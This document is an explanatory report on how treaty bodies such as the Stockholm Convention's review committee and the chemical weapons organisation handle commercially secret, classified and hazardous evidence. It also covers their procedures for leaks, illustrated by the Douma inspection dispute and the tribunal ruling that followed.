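# Confidential and Hazardous Information as Evidence in International Listing Decisions

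## What is a treaty listing, and why is some of its evidence withheld?

Many treaties, including ones on chemical weapons, narcotic drugs and industrial pollutants, control dangerous items by putting them on a list. The main text sets out what governments must do about the items, such as ban them, restrict their use or declare stocks of them. A separate schedule, which some treaties call an annex or a control list, names the items. A listing is the decision to add an item to the schedule. It has legal effects for the states that have joined the treaty and, through their national laws, for the companies and people who make, sell or use the item.

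Lists let governments respond to a new hazard without renegotiating the treaty. But a state may be bound by a decision it did little to shape, so the evidence behind that decision is important. Some of that evidence never becomes public. It may be a manufacturer's trade secret, a government may have classified it, or publishing it might help someone do harm. "Withheld evidence" means any evidence that a body uses to make a decision but does not publish, whatever the reason.

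### The steps of a listing

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, for example, controls chemicals that are toxic, last for years in the environment, build up in living tissue and travel far from where they were released. Governments adopted it in 2001 with 12 chemicals on its lists, and it now has 186 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025), which covers the 2025 meeting of the treaty's expert committee. A party is a state, or a regional body such as the European Union, that has agreed to be bound by the treaty. Annex A lists chemicals that parties must eliminate, Annex B those they must restrict, and Annex C those produced unintentionally, for example when waste burns. Article 8 sets out the procedure for adding a chemical to these annexes (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic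 Pollutants*, 2001).

Any government that is party to the treaty can start the process by proposing a chemical. It must supply a prescribed set of information, which the treaty's secretariat checks for completeness. In 2026, Norway and the European Union each proposed a different flame retardant used in plastics. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* reports that both were on the agenda for a first screening that September.

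The proposal then goes to a review committee of 31 government-designated experts. The committee screens the chemical against written criteria for persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and adverse effects. If the chemical meets them, the committee drafts a risk profile to decide whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. If so, it weighs possible controls against their social and economic costs in a risk management evaluation. Parties and observers can submit information during the review and comment on the draft risk profile. Lack of full scientific certainty is not grounds for stopping a proposal. The committee seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach one, as it did for the pesticide endosulfan.

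In 2025, the committee stalled over the quality of the evidence on a large family of brominated dioxins and furans. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and data exist for only some of them. The drafters had filled gaps by inferring from better-known chlorinated relatives, and members from India, China and the Maldives found the case unconvincing. The Indian member cited several studies in support, but the chair ruled that the full meeting could not discuss them because they were not in the draft profile and the committee's working group had not discussed them. Nothing suggests that the studies were secret, but the ruling rests on the principle that the committee should discuss only evidence its members have had the chance to read, which is harder to uphold when evidence is withheld.

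Accounts of that meeting differ. In a press release, BRS Conventions (2025), the joint secretariat of the Stockholm treaty and two sister treaties, said the experts had agreed that the chemicals met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants and lacked consensus only on global action. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded disagreement over whether the chemicals met the criteria on transport and on harm to human health. The accounts can be partly reconciled, because the committee had already passed the chemicals at the screening stage in 2024 and was now applying the stricter standard of the risk profile. But even though the drafts in this review were public, an outsider who read only the press release would have thought the evidence was less disputed than the Bulletin reported.

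The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member governments, makes the listing decision. It tries for consensus but can adopt a listing by a three-quarters vote. So far it has listed all 22 pollutants that the committee recommended, though not always on the committee's terms. In 2025 it listed a pesticide and two groups of industrial chemicals, with exemptions that the committee had not recommended. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, offered two explanations: some countries had looked into their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee had finished, and some sectors, including defence, had not been forthcoming with information. His remark does not establish that secrecy was the cause, but it does show that missing evidence can lead governments to grant exemptions that no expert has examined.

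The last step is national law. An amendment to the main text of the Convention binds only the parties that ratify it, but a listing takes effect for every party that hasn't opted out, one year after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, sends out formal notice. (Some parties declared on joining that they must opt in to each listing.) The notice for one group of fluorinated chemicals, in a copy held by the University of Oregon (2022), is dated 16 November 2022, so the year ended in November 2023. Some parties take far longer to adopt a listing. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022) gives 1 August 2022 as the date a group of listings came into force for Canada, and the conference had adopted the oldest of them in 2011.

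A listing first affects many firms at this stage. *From Raincoats To Conveyor Belts* (Frittelli Davies, 2026) describes how South Africa's environment department gave companies 30 days, until 16 March 2026, to apply for exemptions from the bans agreed the year before. A company could still argue about its own use of a chemical, but whether the chemical belonged on the list had been settled months earlier.

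### Three reasons for withholding evidence

Evidence can be blacked out because it is a commercial secret, a state secret or an information hazard, and the redacted page can look the same in each case. The three reasons differ in whom disclosure would harm, and most of their other differences follow from that.

| Reason | Whom disclosure harms | Who may consent to it | Does the sensitivity fade? | Does removing details solve the problem? |
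|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | The firm that owns the data | The firm | Usually, as rivals catch up | Often |
| State secrecy | The state, its forces and its informants | The state that owns the secret | Often, but unevenly | In part |
| Information hazard | Third parties, most of them unknown | Nobody | Not reliably, and it can grow | Only if the danger lies in the details |

Confidential business information is commercial or technical data whose disclosure would harm the firm that owns it, such as a recipe, a customer list or a factory's production volume. Because the firm bears the loss, it can agree to disclose, perhaps in exchange for an exemption. The secret also tends to lose value as competitors take products apart and hire away staff. Reviewers often don't need the sensitive part. To judge whether a chemical is a pollutant, they need to know what it does in a river,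 but seldom how the factory makes it. A range may also be as useful as an exact figure. Norway's nomination, as summarised in the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*, gives the chemical's annual imports in the EU as 10,000 to 100,000 tons, which is imprecise but enough to show large-scale use.

Under Article 9 of the Stockholm Convention, information on the health and safety of humans and the environment does not count as confidential, and parties protect other confidential information on terms they agree between them. The convention's guidance documents also include the committee's code of practice for confidential material. The Article 9 rule suits pollutants because people who know how toxic a chemical is can avoid it. The rule would be hard to apply in a weapons treaty, because the lethality of a poison is health and safety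 information that is also useful to a poisoner. This difficulty arose with the Novichok nerve agents, which the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added to that treaty's schedules in 2019.

State secrets protect the state that holds them, along with its soldiers, its methods and its informants. That state can consent to disclosure, but if an ally supplied the material, the ally will normally expect a say. Many such secrets become less sensitive with time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) suggested in *Information Hazards* that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. The name of a living informant can stay sensitive for much longer. Removing details helps less than it does with trade secrets, because the weight of an intelligence claim often depends on how the government obtained it. Without its source, "We know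 that this programme exists" is weak evidence, because a reader cannot tell whether it rests on a photograph or a rumour.

Bostrom also supplied the standard definition of an information hazard, which is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition covers a firm's fear of losing its intellectual property and a state's fear of strengthening an enemy, so trade secrets and military secrets can be information hazards too. For listing decisions, it is more useful to limit the term to true information whose spread could itself enable harm, regardless of who owns it. The people at risk are then third parties, most of whom cannot be identified beforehand and so cannot be asked for their consent. A firm can waive protection of its own trade secret, but neither a firm nor a government that holds hazardous information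 has standing to accept the danger on behalf of strangers.

Time also does less to make hazardous information safe to release. Bostrom pointed out that the genomes of several very dangerous pathogens were already in the public domain while machines for making DNA were getting better and easier to obtain. As those machines improve and spread, more people could act on the same genome. A good vaccine or detector might make the information safer, but no one can predict when that will happen.

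Whether redaction works depends on which part of the information is dangerous. Bostrom distinguishes data, idea and attention hazards. In a data hazard, the danger is in specifics, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence, which an editor can cut. An idea hazard remains after such cuts because a capable reader can work out the specifics from the general approach, and sometimes a rival only needs to learn that a thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among many possible methods, and an official body shortens that search when it singles one out, as a control list necessarily does. Keeping quiet can also fail, because an adversary can infer from a clumsy attempt at concealment that there is something worth finding.

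A claim of hazard still doesn't deserve automatic deference. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of openness outweigh the risk, and he warned that policies of restriction have often served special interests. The label is tempting because a company that passes off a trade secret as an information hazard gets secrecy that nobody can waive and that has no natural end. Real files will also involve overlapping reasons for secrecy. Even if a defence contractor gave up its commercial claim to a production method and the ministry declassified it, the method could still be too dangerous to publish. A body that wants to keep these reasons separate has to record a reason for each passage it withholds, rather than put a single label on the whole file.

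### Five tests of contestability

A decision is contestable when those it affects can understand it, answer it, have somebody independent review it and get it reopened. Those affected may be states, firms, or individuals whom a listing names. Five tests make the idea easier to apply:

1. Reason: the affected party knows why the body made, or proposes to make, the decision.
2. Answer: it sees enough of the evidence to reply to it.
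3. Hearing: it can put its reply before the decision falls.
4. Review: it can reach a reviewer who is independent of those who decided.
5. Reopening: it can have the matter looked at again when facts or evidence change.

The Stockholm procedure, where most evidence is open, does well on the first three. The committee's evaluations and draft profiles go to all parties and observers, and governments may pass on the invitation to comment. The UK environment department did so in Defra's *Call for comments on a revised draft risk profile* (2026), which covered the same dioxins that had divided the committee. Firms and their trade associations are responsible for watching for these calls. Listings can also be reopened. In 2025 the conference added an exemption for certain aircraft uses to the existing listing of UV-328, a plastics additive.

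The treaty is weakest on review. A government may go to the Conference of the Parties if the committee has twice set aside its proposal to list a chemical. Article 8 gives no similar route to firms, or to governments that think the committee accepted a weak proposal, though a government that disagrees with a listing can opt out of it. The conference is also not independent, because it makes the listing decisions itself. So even a fairly open treaty fails one of the tests, and withheld evidence does not explain every shortfall.

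Commercial secrecy causes problems mostly when outsiders try to answer the evidence. If a firm submits a favourable study in confidence, rival producers, importing countries and health groups may learn its conclusion but cannot examine its method. This can often be fixed, because the firm can agree to a summary or the listing body can ask for the data in a less revealing form.

When the evidence is a state secret, a government may be unable to give even the reason for a listing without exposing its source. An independent reviewer can see the evidence only if the government making the claim grants access, and that government may also have a vote on the listing. Secrecy also makes a decision harder to reopen, because a party that never learned the ground for it cannot show that the ground no longer holds.

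When a listing body withholds evidence because the information is hazardous, it can usually still give its reasons in general terms, unless the idea itself is the danger. The lasting difficulties are in letting the affected party answer the evidence and in having the evidence reviewed. The party cannot bargain for the evidence, because nobody has the right to release it, and cannot count on it becoming harmless with time. The body can let a few vetted scientists read the file, but each additional reader might leak it, and the people competent to judge it may well have worked for the laboratories or governments behind it. The decision is also harder to reopen, because new evidence usually comes from another laboratory repeating the work, and that laboratory would need the withheld details.

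## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention grade confidential information?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It lists chemicals in three schedules, each with a different level of control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that parties to the convention comply. The Stockholm treaty's review committee works from documents, but the OPCW also sends inspectors into chemical plants and military sites, so it regularly handles information that companies and armed forces want to keep secret.

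Much of this information starts with private firms. Britain's national authority, a government office, contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect data on their chemical activities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The office then submits Britain's declarations to the OPCW through a secure online system, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. The OPCW therefore treats the government as the source, and its rules give the state that supplied a document control over it, even if the document contains a company's secrets.

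Those rules are in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, and the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, which turns the annex's principles into procedures. The annex is part of the treaty and, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, has the same binding force as the articles. The parties adopted the policy in 1997 and amended it in 2005 and again in the revision published as OPCW (2017).

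### Two routes to confidentiality

Information becomes confidential if it concerns the state that supplied it and that state designates it as confidential. It also becomes confidential if the OPCW's Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the state concerned or to the working of the convention.

The Director-General has to balance four factors: the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a firm, a person or the convention; the advantage it could give someone; the needs of verification; and the benefit of letting the public know how the treaty works. A state "could also consider" these factors when it designates its own information, but it doesn't have to, and the rules on designation don't require it to give reasons. Those rules do forbid a state to use confidentiality to conceal a breach of the treaty. A state also cannot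 stop the OPCW from circulating information that the convention entitles all parties to receive.

An unclassified document is not automatically public. Unlike the Stockholm procedure, which is open by default, the annex allows the OPCW to publish information it obtains through the convention only where a specific rule permits it. In guidance for national authorities, OPCW (2008) confirmed that it publishes nothing it receives from a member state without that state's consent, whatever the classification.

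### The three tiers

Under the OPCW policy, each confidential document gets one of three classification tiers, defined by the damage that unauthorised disclosure could do. The tier determines how people must protect the document.

| Tier | Damage test | Examples in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Disclosure would be "prejudicial" to the convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a company, a government body or a citizen of a member state | General reports on verification results; routine confidential letters between states and the OPCW's staff |
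| OPCW Protected | Disclosure may cause "substantial damage" to any of these | Unpublished information on production processes; inspection plans; inspection reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause "serious damage" to the convention, including its aims and purpose, or to the national security or commercial secrecy of those same parties | Samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; site plans; lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

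The policy's examples for each tier are only a guide, and a state's annual declarations appear in all three because the state decides how sensitive they are. The policy's glossary does not define "substantial" or "serious" damage, so two governments could reasonably put similar documents in different tiers. The annex called for criteria "to be applied uniformly", but this is hard to achieve when the policy also gives each state the primary authority to classify what it supplies.

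The choice of tier depends on only two of the Director-General's four factors, the damage disclosure could cause and the advantage it could give someone. The policy covers the other two with a general rule that classification must not impair verification and should allow general information to be published in a less sensitive form. An official choosing between Protected and Highly Protected therefore has no duty to consider how useful the document would be to the public.

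### Who may read a classified document

Under the policy, a document's tier, such as Restricted or Highly Protected, governs how people protect it but not who may read it. Access depends on need-to-know, the rule that a person sees confidential information only if their task requires it. Even so, fewer people may often have access in practice to a Highly Protected document than to a Restricted one.

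Higher tiers require stricter handling. OPCW staff normally need a senior colleague's consent before copying a Highly Protected document, and they must record and number the copies. They also need written authorisation, case by case, to read Highly Protected material. Access depends on whether a person's work requires the information, so seniority alone gives nobody a right to read a file. The OPCW must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing a staff member to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory.

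Governments have a stronger right, because the OPCW annex requires the organisation to give all parties the data they need to be sure that the others are complying. This covers national declarations, general reports on verification, and any other information that all parties must receive under the convention. The policy treats each party's need to know this material as unconditional, so the other parties can obtain a government's annual declaration even if that government marks it Highly Protected. Otherwise a state could hide an awkward declaration from its rivals by choosing the highest tier.

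The tier does affect how a document is delivered. In 2008, a state's representative had to collect confidential papers in person, and OPCW allowed each country one copy of each official meeting document. Two staff members had to be present when papers on verification were handed over. The organisation now also runs a secure online exchange. OPCW (2026) reported that 69 parties had registered on it by 21 April 2026, with 137 active users. A government that receives classified material must protect it at least as well as its own comparable secrets and may use it only in connection with its rights and duties under the convention.

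### Originator control and release

The state that supplied a document chooses its tier, and nobody at the OPCW can lower that tier without the state's written consent. This is originator control, the principle that the source of information decides how others may treat it. Other governments that hold the document, and OPCW staff at the level of branch head or above, may request a change if they have a clear operational need, but the originating state can refuse.

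This control also applies to documents that the OPCW writes using the information. A staff member who drafts a report gives it a provisional tier, which the Director-General can confirm or change. If the report draws on a state's confidential data, it must normally carry at least the tier that the state chose. It may need a higher one, because facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined.

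A single sensitive paragraph could therefore restrict access to a long report. The policy lets authors avoid that by marking paragraphs individually or by moving the sensitive parts to a confidential annex. The OPCW made a similar split in 2018, when it published a summary of its findings on the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, and kept the chemical's identity in a report for governments.

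Under the policy, a classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an expiry date. The annex had asked for a system that ensured "the justified durability of the confidential nature of information", which suggests that secrecy should last only as long as there is a reason for it. The policy encourages reviews, and the Director-General may ask states to declassify old records when the organisation clears its archives, but a state that doesn't reply in effect extends the classification, even if the information is no longer sensitive.

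A declassified document still needs separate approval before release, which the policy defines as disclosure to anyone outside the OPCW and the governments of its member states. The Director-General can publish basic facts about the organisation and general information that does not relate to a particular state. He or she can also publish unclassified information about a state if that state agrees.

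Releasing confidential information takes more steps. The Director-General drafts a proposal for release and, where possible, has staff convert the information into a less sensitive form. The state that supplied the information, or the state it concerns, must consent in writing. The proposal then goes to the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all member states, or to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. If the information concerns a particular state and that state expressly requests or agrees to its release, no further consultation is necessary.

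Under the policy, the OPCW can release confidential information to recipients such as the UN Security Council or the International Court of Justice without publishing it. It can require the recipient to return the material after a set period, or only show it on a screen during a meeting.

A state must not avoid its obligations under the convention by withholding consent to the release of information. But the release procedure does not specify who decides whether a refusal breaks this rule, and it does not provide for release without consent if the refusal does, so the originating state has close to a veto.

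### An inspection report from the plant to headquarters

Suppose OPCW inspectors visit a chemical plant to check its government's declaration. Part II of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the general timetable and the rights of each side.

After a briefing of no more than three hours, the inspectors ask to see the plant's process flow diagram, which shows how materials move through the equipment. The diagram is a standard example of Highly Protected information, but in most inspections it can stay at the plant, where inspectors study it and give it the highest level of protection. The OPCW then doesn't have to classify it, because it never enters the organisation's files. A representative of the plant or the government takes any photographs the inspectors want, and each side keeps a copy. These representatives also normally take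 any samples, while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse the samples on site where possible. If they send samples away, at least two approved laboratories must test them, and the policy requires those laboratories to sign secrecy agreements.

The team gives the government its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, along with a list of the samples it will take away and copies of the written data. The team leader signs the document, and a government representative countersigns to confirm having seen it. Under the OPCW policy, the team must treat anything it gathered but left out of this package as irrelevant to the inspection, and must return it or destroy it under the government's supervision. Traces on clothing and equipment count as information under the policy, so inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind.

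The government can't use this procedure to remove an unwelcome finding. If the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that a fact is relevant to compliance, the government isn't allowed to object to including it.

The inspectors have ten days to write the final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors whose observations differ can attach them, and the government can attach comments. The report reaches the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The policy lists inspection reports as an example of Protected documents, but this one will need the higher tier if it reproduces details from the flow diagram. Headquarters staff store it under a code that hides the plant's name as far as effective verification allows, and they record everyone who opens it. If the report leaves doubts, the Director-General asks the government for clarification and,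 if that fails or the facts suggest a breach, informs the Executive Council.

Most of the report's content could stay there indefinitely. But if the Council decided to take the case to the UN Security Council, the Director-General would prepare a version without unneeded technical detail and then have to seek the inspected state's written consent. A government under suspicion would be deciding whether to release evidence against itself. The ban on withholding consent to avoid treaty obligations matters most here, and the lack of anyone to enforce it is a serious weakness.

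### Managed access

A party that suspects another of breaching the convention can use a more adversarial procedure and request a challenge inspection of a particular site, under Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspected state has to let the team in, but the two sides negotiate how much of each place the inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access.

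The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random and enter only those. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's schedules, or the substances they break down into. The inspectors then learn whether a controlled chemical is present without learning what else the plant makes.

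A state that restricts inspectors' access must offer other evidence. If it covers a machine, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the machine has nothing to do with the suspected breach, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use property rights or national security to hide prohibited work. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job, so other governments will learn if the state covered too much.

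The state also has less say over this report than over the release of confidential information. It receives a draft within 20 days of the inspection and may identify confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons that it thinks should stay inside the OPCW. The organisation's staff must consider each request and accept it where possible, but they have discretion over the decision. Detailed information about the suspected breach goes into an appendix that stays at headquarters.

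### How well this suits a listing decision

Some of these methods would work for a listing. A confidential annex lets a body publish its reasoning while protecting a few pages of detail. Testing only for scheduled chemicals shows whether they are present without exposing the rest of a plant's business, and a review committee could ask for similarly narrow evidence. The rule on alternative evidence would also help, because a government that withheld part of its case for a listing would have to support that part another way.

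The OPCW designed the system to check whether states are complying with the convention, whereas a listing depends on facts about a chemical, such as its toxicity and whether it has legitimate uses. The parties' unconditional right to information covers evidence of that kind only if another provision of the convention requires the OPCW to circulate it. Part of the consent rule also fits such evidence poorly, because the annex allows release with the consent of the state "to which the information refers", and a measurement of toxicity doesn't refer to any state. The policy addresses this by also requiring the consent of the state that supplied the information.

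That solution gives a lot of power to a government that proposes a listing and supports it with classified evidence, because the same government argues the case and decides what outsiders may read. Under the release procedure, it could agree to publish the findings that help its case and keep the weaker ones confidential. Other parties with the full file may notice, but they can't publish what they know. A company that makes the chemical has no standing in the procedure. The damage tests include harm to its interests, but it can't see the file, and under OPCW rules it can't decide what happens to its own data once its government has submitted them.

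The system is least suited to information hazards, because no tier has danger to the public as its test. An official could still justify giving a hazardous document the highest tier by arguing that its release might damage the convention's aims, or that a citizen's "interests" include safety from poisoning. The choice of tier also depends partly on the advantage that disclosure would give to an individual, who could be a would-be poisoner. These readings are strained, because the drafters' examples are production data, customer lists and site plans.

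Even if the official succeeds, the Highly Protected label brings rules meant for a different kind of secret. The originating state can agree to release the document, even though the danger falls on others. And if the convention entitles every party to receive the document, the label does not reduce the number of governments that can obtain it. That may be acceptable for a trade secret, as long as each government handles the document carefully, but every additional copy of instructions for making a poison is another possible source of a leak. The policy has procedures for investigating breaches, but they cannot make the instructions secret again.

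## What happens when confidential information leaks from the chemical weapons organisation?

When confidential information leaks from the OPCW, its Director-General must investigate, and the consequences depend mainly on who disclosed it. Section D of the OPCW annex sets out the duty to investigate and the main sanctions, and Part IX of the OPCW policy gives the detailed procedure. These rules are easiest to apply when a staff member or a government has simply disclosed someone else's secret. The best-known case, over an investigation in Douma, Syria, was harder because the two men the OPCW accused of breaching confidentiality were accusing it of hiding evidence.

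### From suspicion to report

The policy distinguishes a breach from a violation. A breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, company or government, whatever the motive and whether or not harm results. A violation is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing is disclosed. An inspector who leaves a Highly Protected file on a train commits a violation, even if a colleague finds it unopened. If a stranger reads it, there is also a breach. The policy states that the two overlap considerably in practice, but the distinction lets the OPCW act before information is disclosed.

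The Director-General must open an investigation if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, which means facts that can be stated and support a reasonable belief. A member government's allegation of a breach also requires an investigation. The government should make the allegation in writing and, if it can, say what information leaked, when and where, and what damage it expects. A company that suspects the OPCW of leaking its trade secrets can't compel an investigation, so it needs its government to allege a breach.

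After notifying the staff and governments involved, the Director-General conducts a preliminary review to see whether there is a prima facie case, meaning that the evidence, if true, would allow a sensible person to find that someone broke the rules. The threshold is low because the reviewer doesn't yet have to decide whether the evidence is true. If the case falls short, the Director-General may close it. If it passes and a government's interests are at stake, the Director-General informs the Executive Council. Investigators can then examine records, interview staff in confidence, and consult governments and any companies those governments nominate. Staff must cooperate, but investigators may not coerce anyone.

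A prima facie case also allows interim measures. The Director-General can take a serving staff member off certain work, cut off access to files, stop their pay or, if the case looks serious, suspend them. A registered letter must give the grounds and explain any right of recourse. If a government is suspected, the Director-General can ask how it handled the information and propose action to the Executive Council. If a private person is suspected, the OPCW needs help from the government of the country concerned.

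If the investigation lasts more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report that explains the delay. It goes to everyone entitled to the full final report except the people under investigation. If the obstacles persist, the Director-General can close the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes over secrecy, to take up the case.

The final report has a full and a modified form. The full form is confidential, sets out the facts in detail, and goes to those directly involved, including accused staff and any government that complained. The modified form omits confidential material and irrelevant private details, and any member government may ask for it. If the report finds a breach, it should assess the severity by considering intent, the obligations broken, the actual or potential damage, and any private advantage. It should exonerate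 the accused if it finds neither a breach nor a violation.

### Penalties and immunity

| Who disclosed the information | What can follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serving staff | Disciplinary measures under the staff rules, in proportion to the severity of the breach and the person's responsibility | They punish the person but do nothing for the owner of the secret |
| Former staff | Written censure, a bar on working for the OPCW again, or loss of entitlements such as provident fund money | Censure and a bar matter little to someone who does not want to return |
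| A private person or company | Legal action by the government that has jurisdiction | If that state is outside the convention, the OPCW can only encourage it to act |
| A member state | A duty to help resolve the matter and take legal action, with possible referral to the Executive Council or the Confidentiality Commission | The state may have to act against its own officials |

OPCW staff may have immunity from national courts for what they did in their jobs, and may keep it after they leave. The Director-General can consider waiving it only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established individual responsibility, and damage has resulted. Even after a waiver, a government still has to bring the case.

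The Director-General has a lot of power in this procedure. He or she decides whether to investigate, directs the work and chooses the penalty. For former staff, the Director-General doesn't have to consult the OPCW's disciplinary committee first. Staff can appeal, but only after the decision.

### The Confidentiality Commission

A government that asked for an investigation and is dissatisfied with the result can ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case. The Conference of the States Parties appoints the commission's 20 members, four from each of five world regions. They serve in a personal capacity for up to three consecutive two-year terms. The members for 2023 to 2025 included citizens of Russia, Ukraine and Britain.

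The commission can hear a dispute between a member government and the OPCW over a breach, a dispute between two governments that both choose to use it, or any other confidentiality dispute that the Conference refers to it. It tries mediation first, normally through a committee with one member from each region. If mediation fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can impose a binding settlement only on two governments that have agreed to accept one. A company whose data leaked or a staff member accused of leaking cannot bring a case to it directly.

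It is unclear from the public record whether the commission has ever decided a dispute, which a firm would want to know when deciding how far to trust the system. The commission must report every year on the cases it has handled, but OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission*, a web page that lists documents about the body, includes reports only from its first two meetings, in 1997 and 1998. At the first meeting, according to OPCW (1997), members elected a chair and drafted their procedures.

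### The Douma leak

Dozens of people died in Douma, on the outskirts of Damascus, in April 2018 after a reported chemical attack. The OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not to identify who. On 1 March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used one, and that the weapon was probably chlorine.

That May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group sympathetic to the Syrian government, published on its website an internal OPCW assessment of two gas cylinders from the scene. Its author, the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, thought someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air. This implied that rebels had staged the attack, as Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) explains. Al-Bab's author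 strongly rejects that theory.

Fernando Arias, the Director-General, opened an investigation in July 2019 and put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge. Two investigators from outside the OPCW assisted her, according to her *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). The team interviewed 29 people over about seven months. In February 2020, the OPCW published its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which referred to the accused only as Inspectors A and B. Their names were already well known. A was Henderson, and B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the mission's interim report.

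The investigators found that Henderson had played a minor supporting role in the mission and had not seen all its evidence. In 2018 he engaged university professors to study the cylinders, although the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He later obtained written authorisation from a senior official who didn't know about that instruction. He told the official that he would give the university only open-source material, but the investigators found Highly Protected files on a USB drive he had given the professors. He also showed his assessment to at least seven staff members who had no need to know its contents.

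Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018, six months before the final report. The investigators found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom did not need to know it. They also noted that he had agreed in writing to the published interim report and had not seen the large body of evidence gathered after he left.

The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had put the assessment online, so the OPCW never established who was behind the leak that prompted the investigation. It still called their breaches "deliberate and premeditated" because of the other disclosures. It censured both men and barred Whelan from working there again.

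A United Nations (2020) document summarises a statement by a former inspector, apparently Henderson. He said that he was not a whistleblower, that he held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that he wanted science and engineering to settle the dispute. Consortium News, which supports the dissenters, reported that Henderson had also sent UN members a longer written account. The outlet argued that this account showed both men had held leading roles, which contradicts the OPCW's description of Henderson's part as minor.

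Whelan (2026) says he first tried to raise his concerns privately. He wrote to Director-General Arias in March 2019 to object that the final report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists, who he says had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. Arias replied in June and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. Whelan then emailed two former colleagues, and Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The same day, the OPCW notified Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak.

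### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from international bodies, and won. The judgment attracted little notice until April 2026. A link printed by Transcend gives its number as 5122. Almassian reports in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions of 2020 and 2022 and found that the organisation had not properly informed Whelan of the charges. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000, according to Al-Bab.

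Most of the people who have written about the ruling had already taken sides. L'AntiDiplomatico's headline, *Douma. L'OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, claims that the tribunal found the OPCW guilty of defamation, which the other accounts don't support. But Almassian, who presents the ruling as a vindication, and Al-Bab, which criticises Whelan, agree that the tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma. The ruling therefore counts against the OPCW's treatment of an accused man but does not change its findings about chlorine.

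The problem with the charges may have arisen because the case against Whelan changed. The OPCW first told him that he was a suspect in the leak to the website. Its investigators then found too little evidence of that and instead faulted him for disclosures to staff. Someone prepared to answer the first allegation would not necessarily be ready for the second.

Access to the evidence was also in dispute. The OPCW investigators said that they had invited both men to its headquarters to read and comment on the draft report. Henderson did not respond, and Whelan set conditions that the investigators considered contrary to OPCW procedures. L'AntiDiplomatico, relaying the journalist Aaron Maté, says that the tribunal criticised the OPCW for never giving Whelan the full report. If so, the organisation did not follow its own policy, which says that accused staff should receive it. *When the Exception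 Becomes the Rule* (Fishman, 2021) explains that the tribunal has also held since 2003 that staff facing discipline must generally have access to all the evidence behind the decision. Staff can therefore have a right to answer evidence even in a system built on secrecy, but Whelan needed an outside tribunal and about six years to enforce it.

### How secrecy limited both sides

Confidentiality made it hard for the dissenters to prove their claims. The toxicologists' advice was Highly Protected, so Whelan couldn't show it to outsiders without breaking the rules again. In October 2019 he gave evidence under the name "Alex" to a sympathetic panel in Brussels, but the supporting documents took weeks to appear. WikiLeaks posted an email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*. Meanwhile, his supporters treated his claims as fact. Whelan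 had reportedly said that his original draft called the incident "non chemical-related", but the leaked draft gave this as only one possibility.

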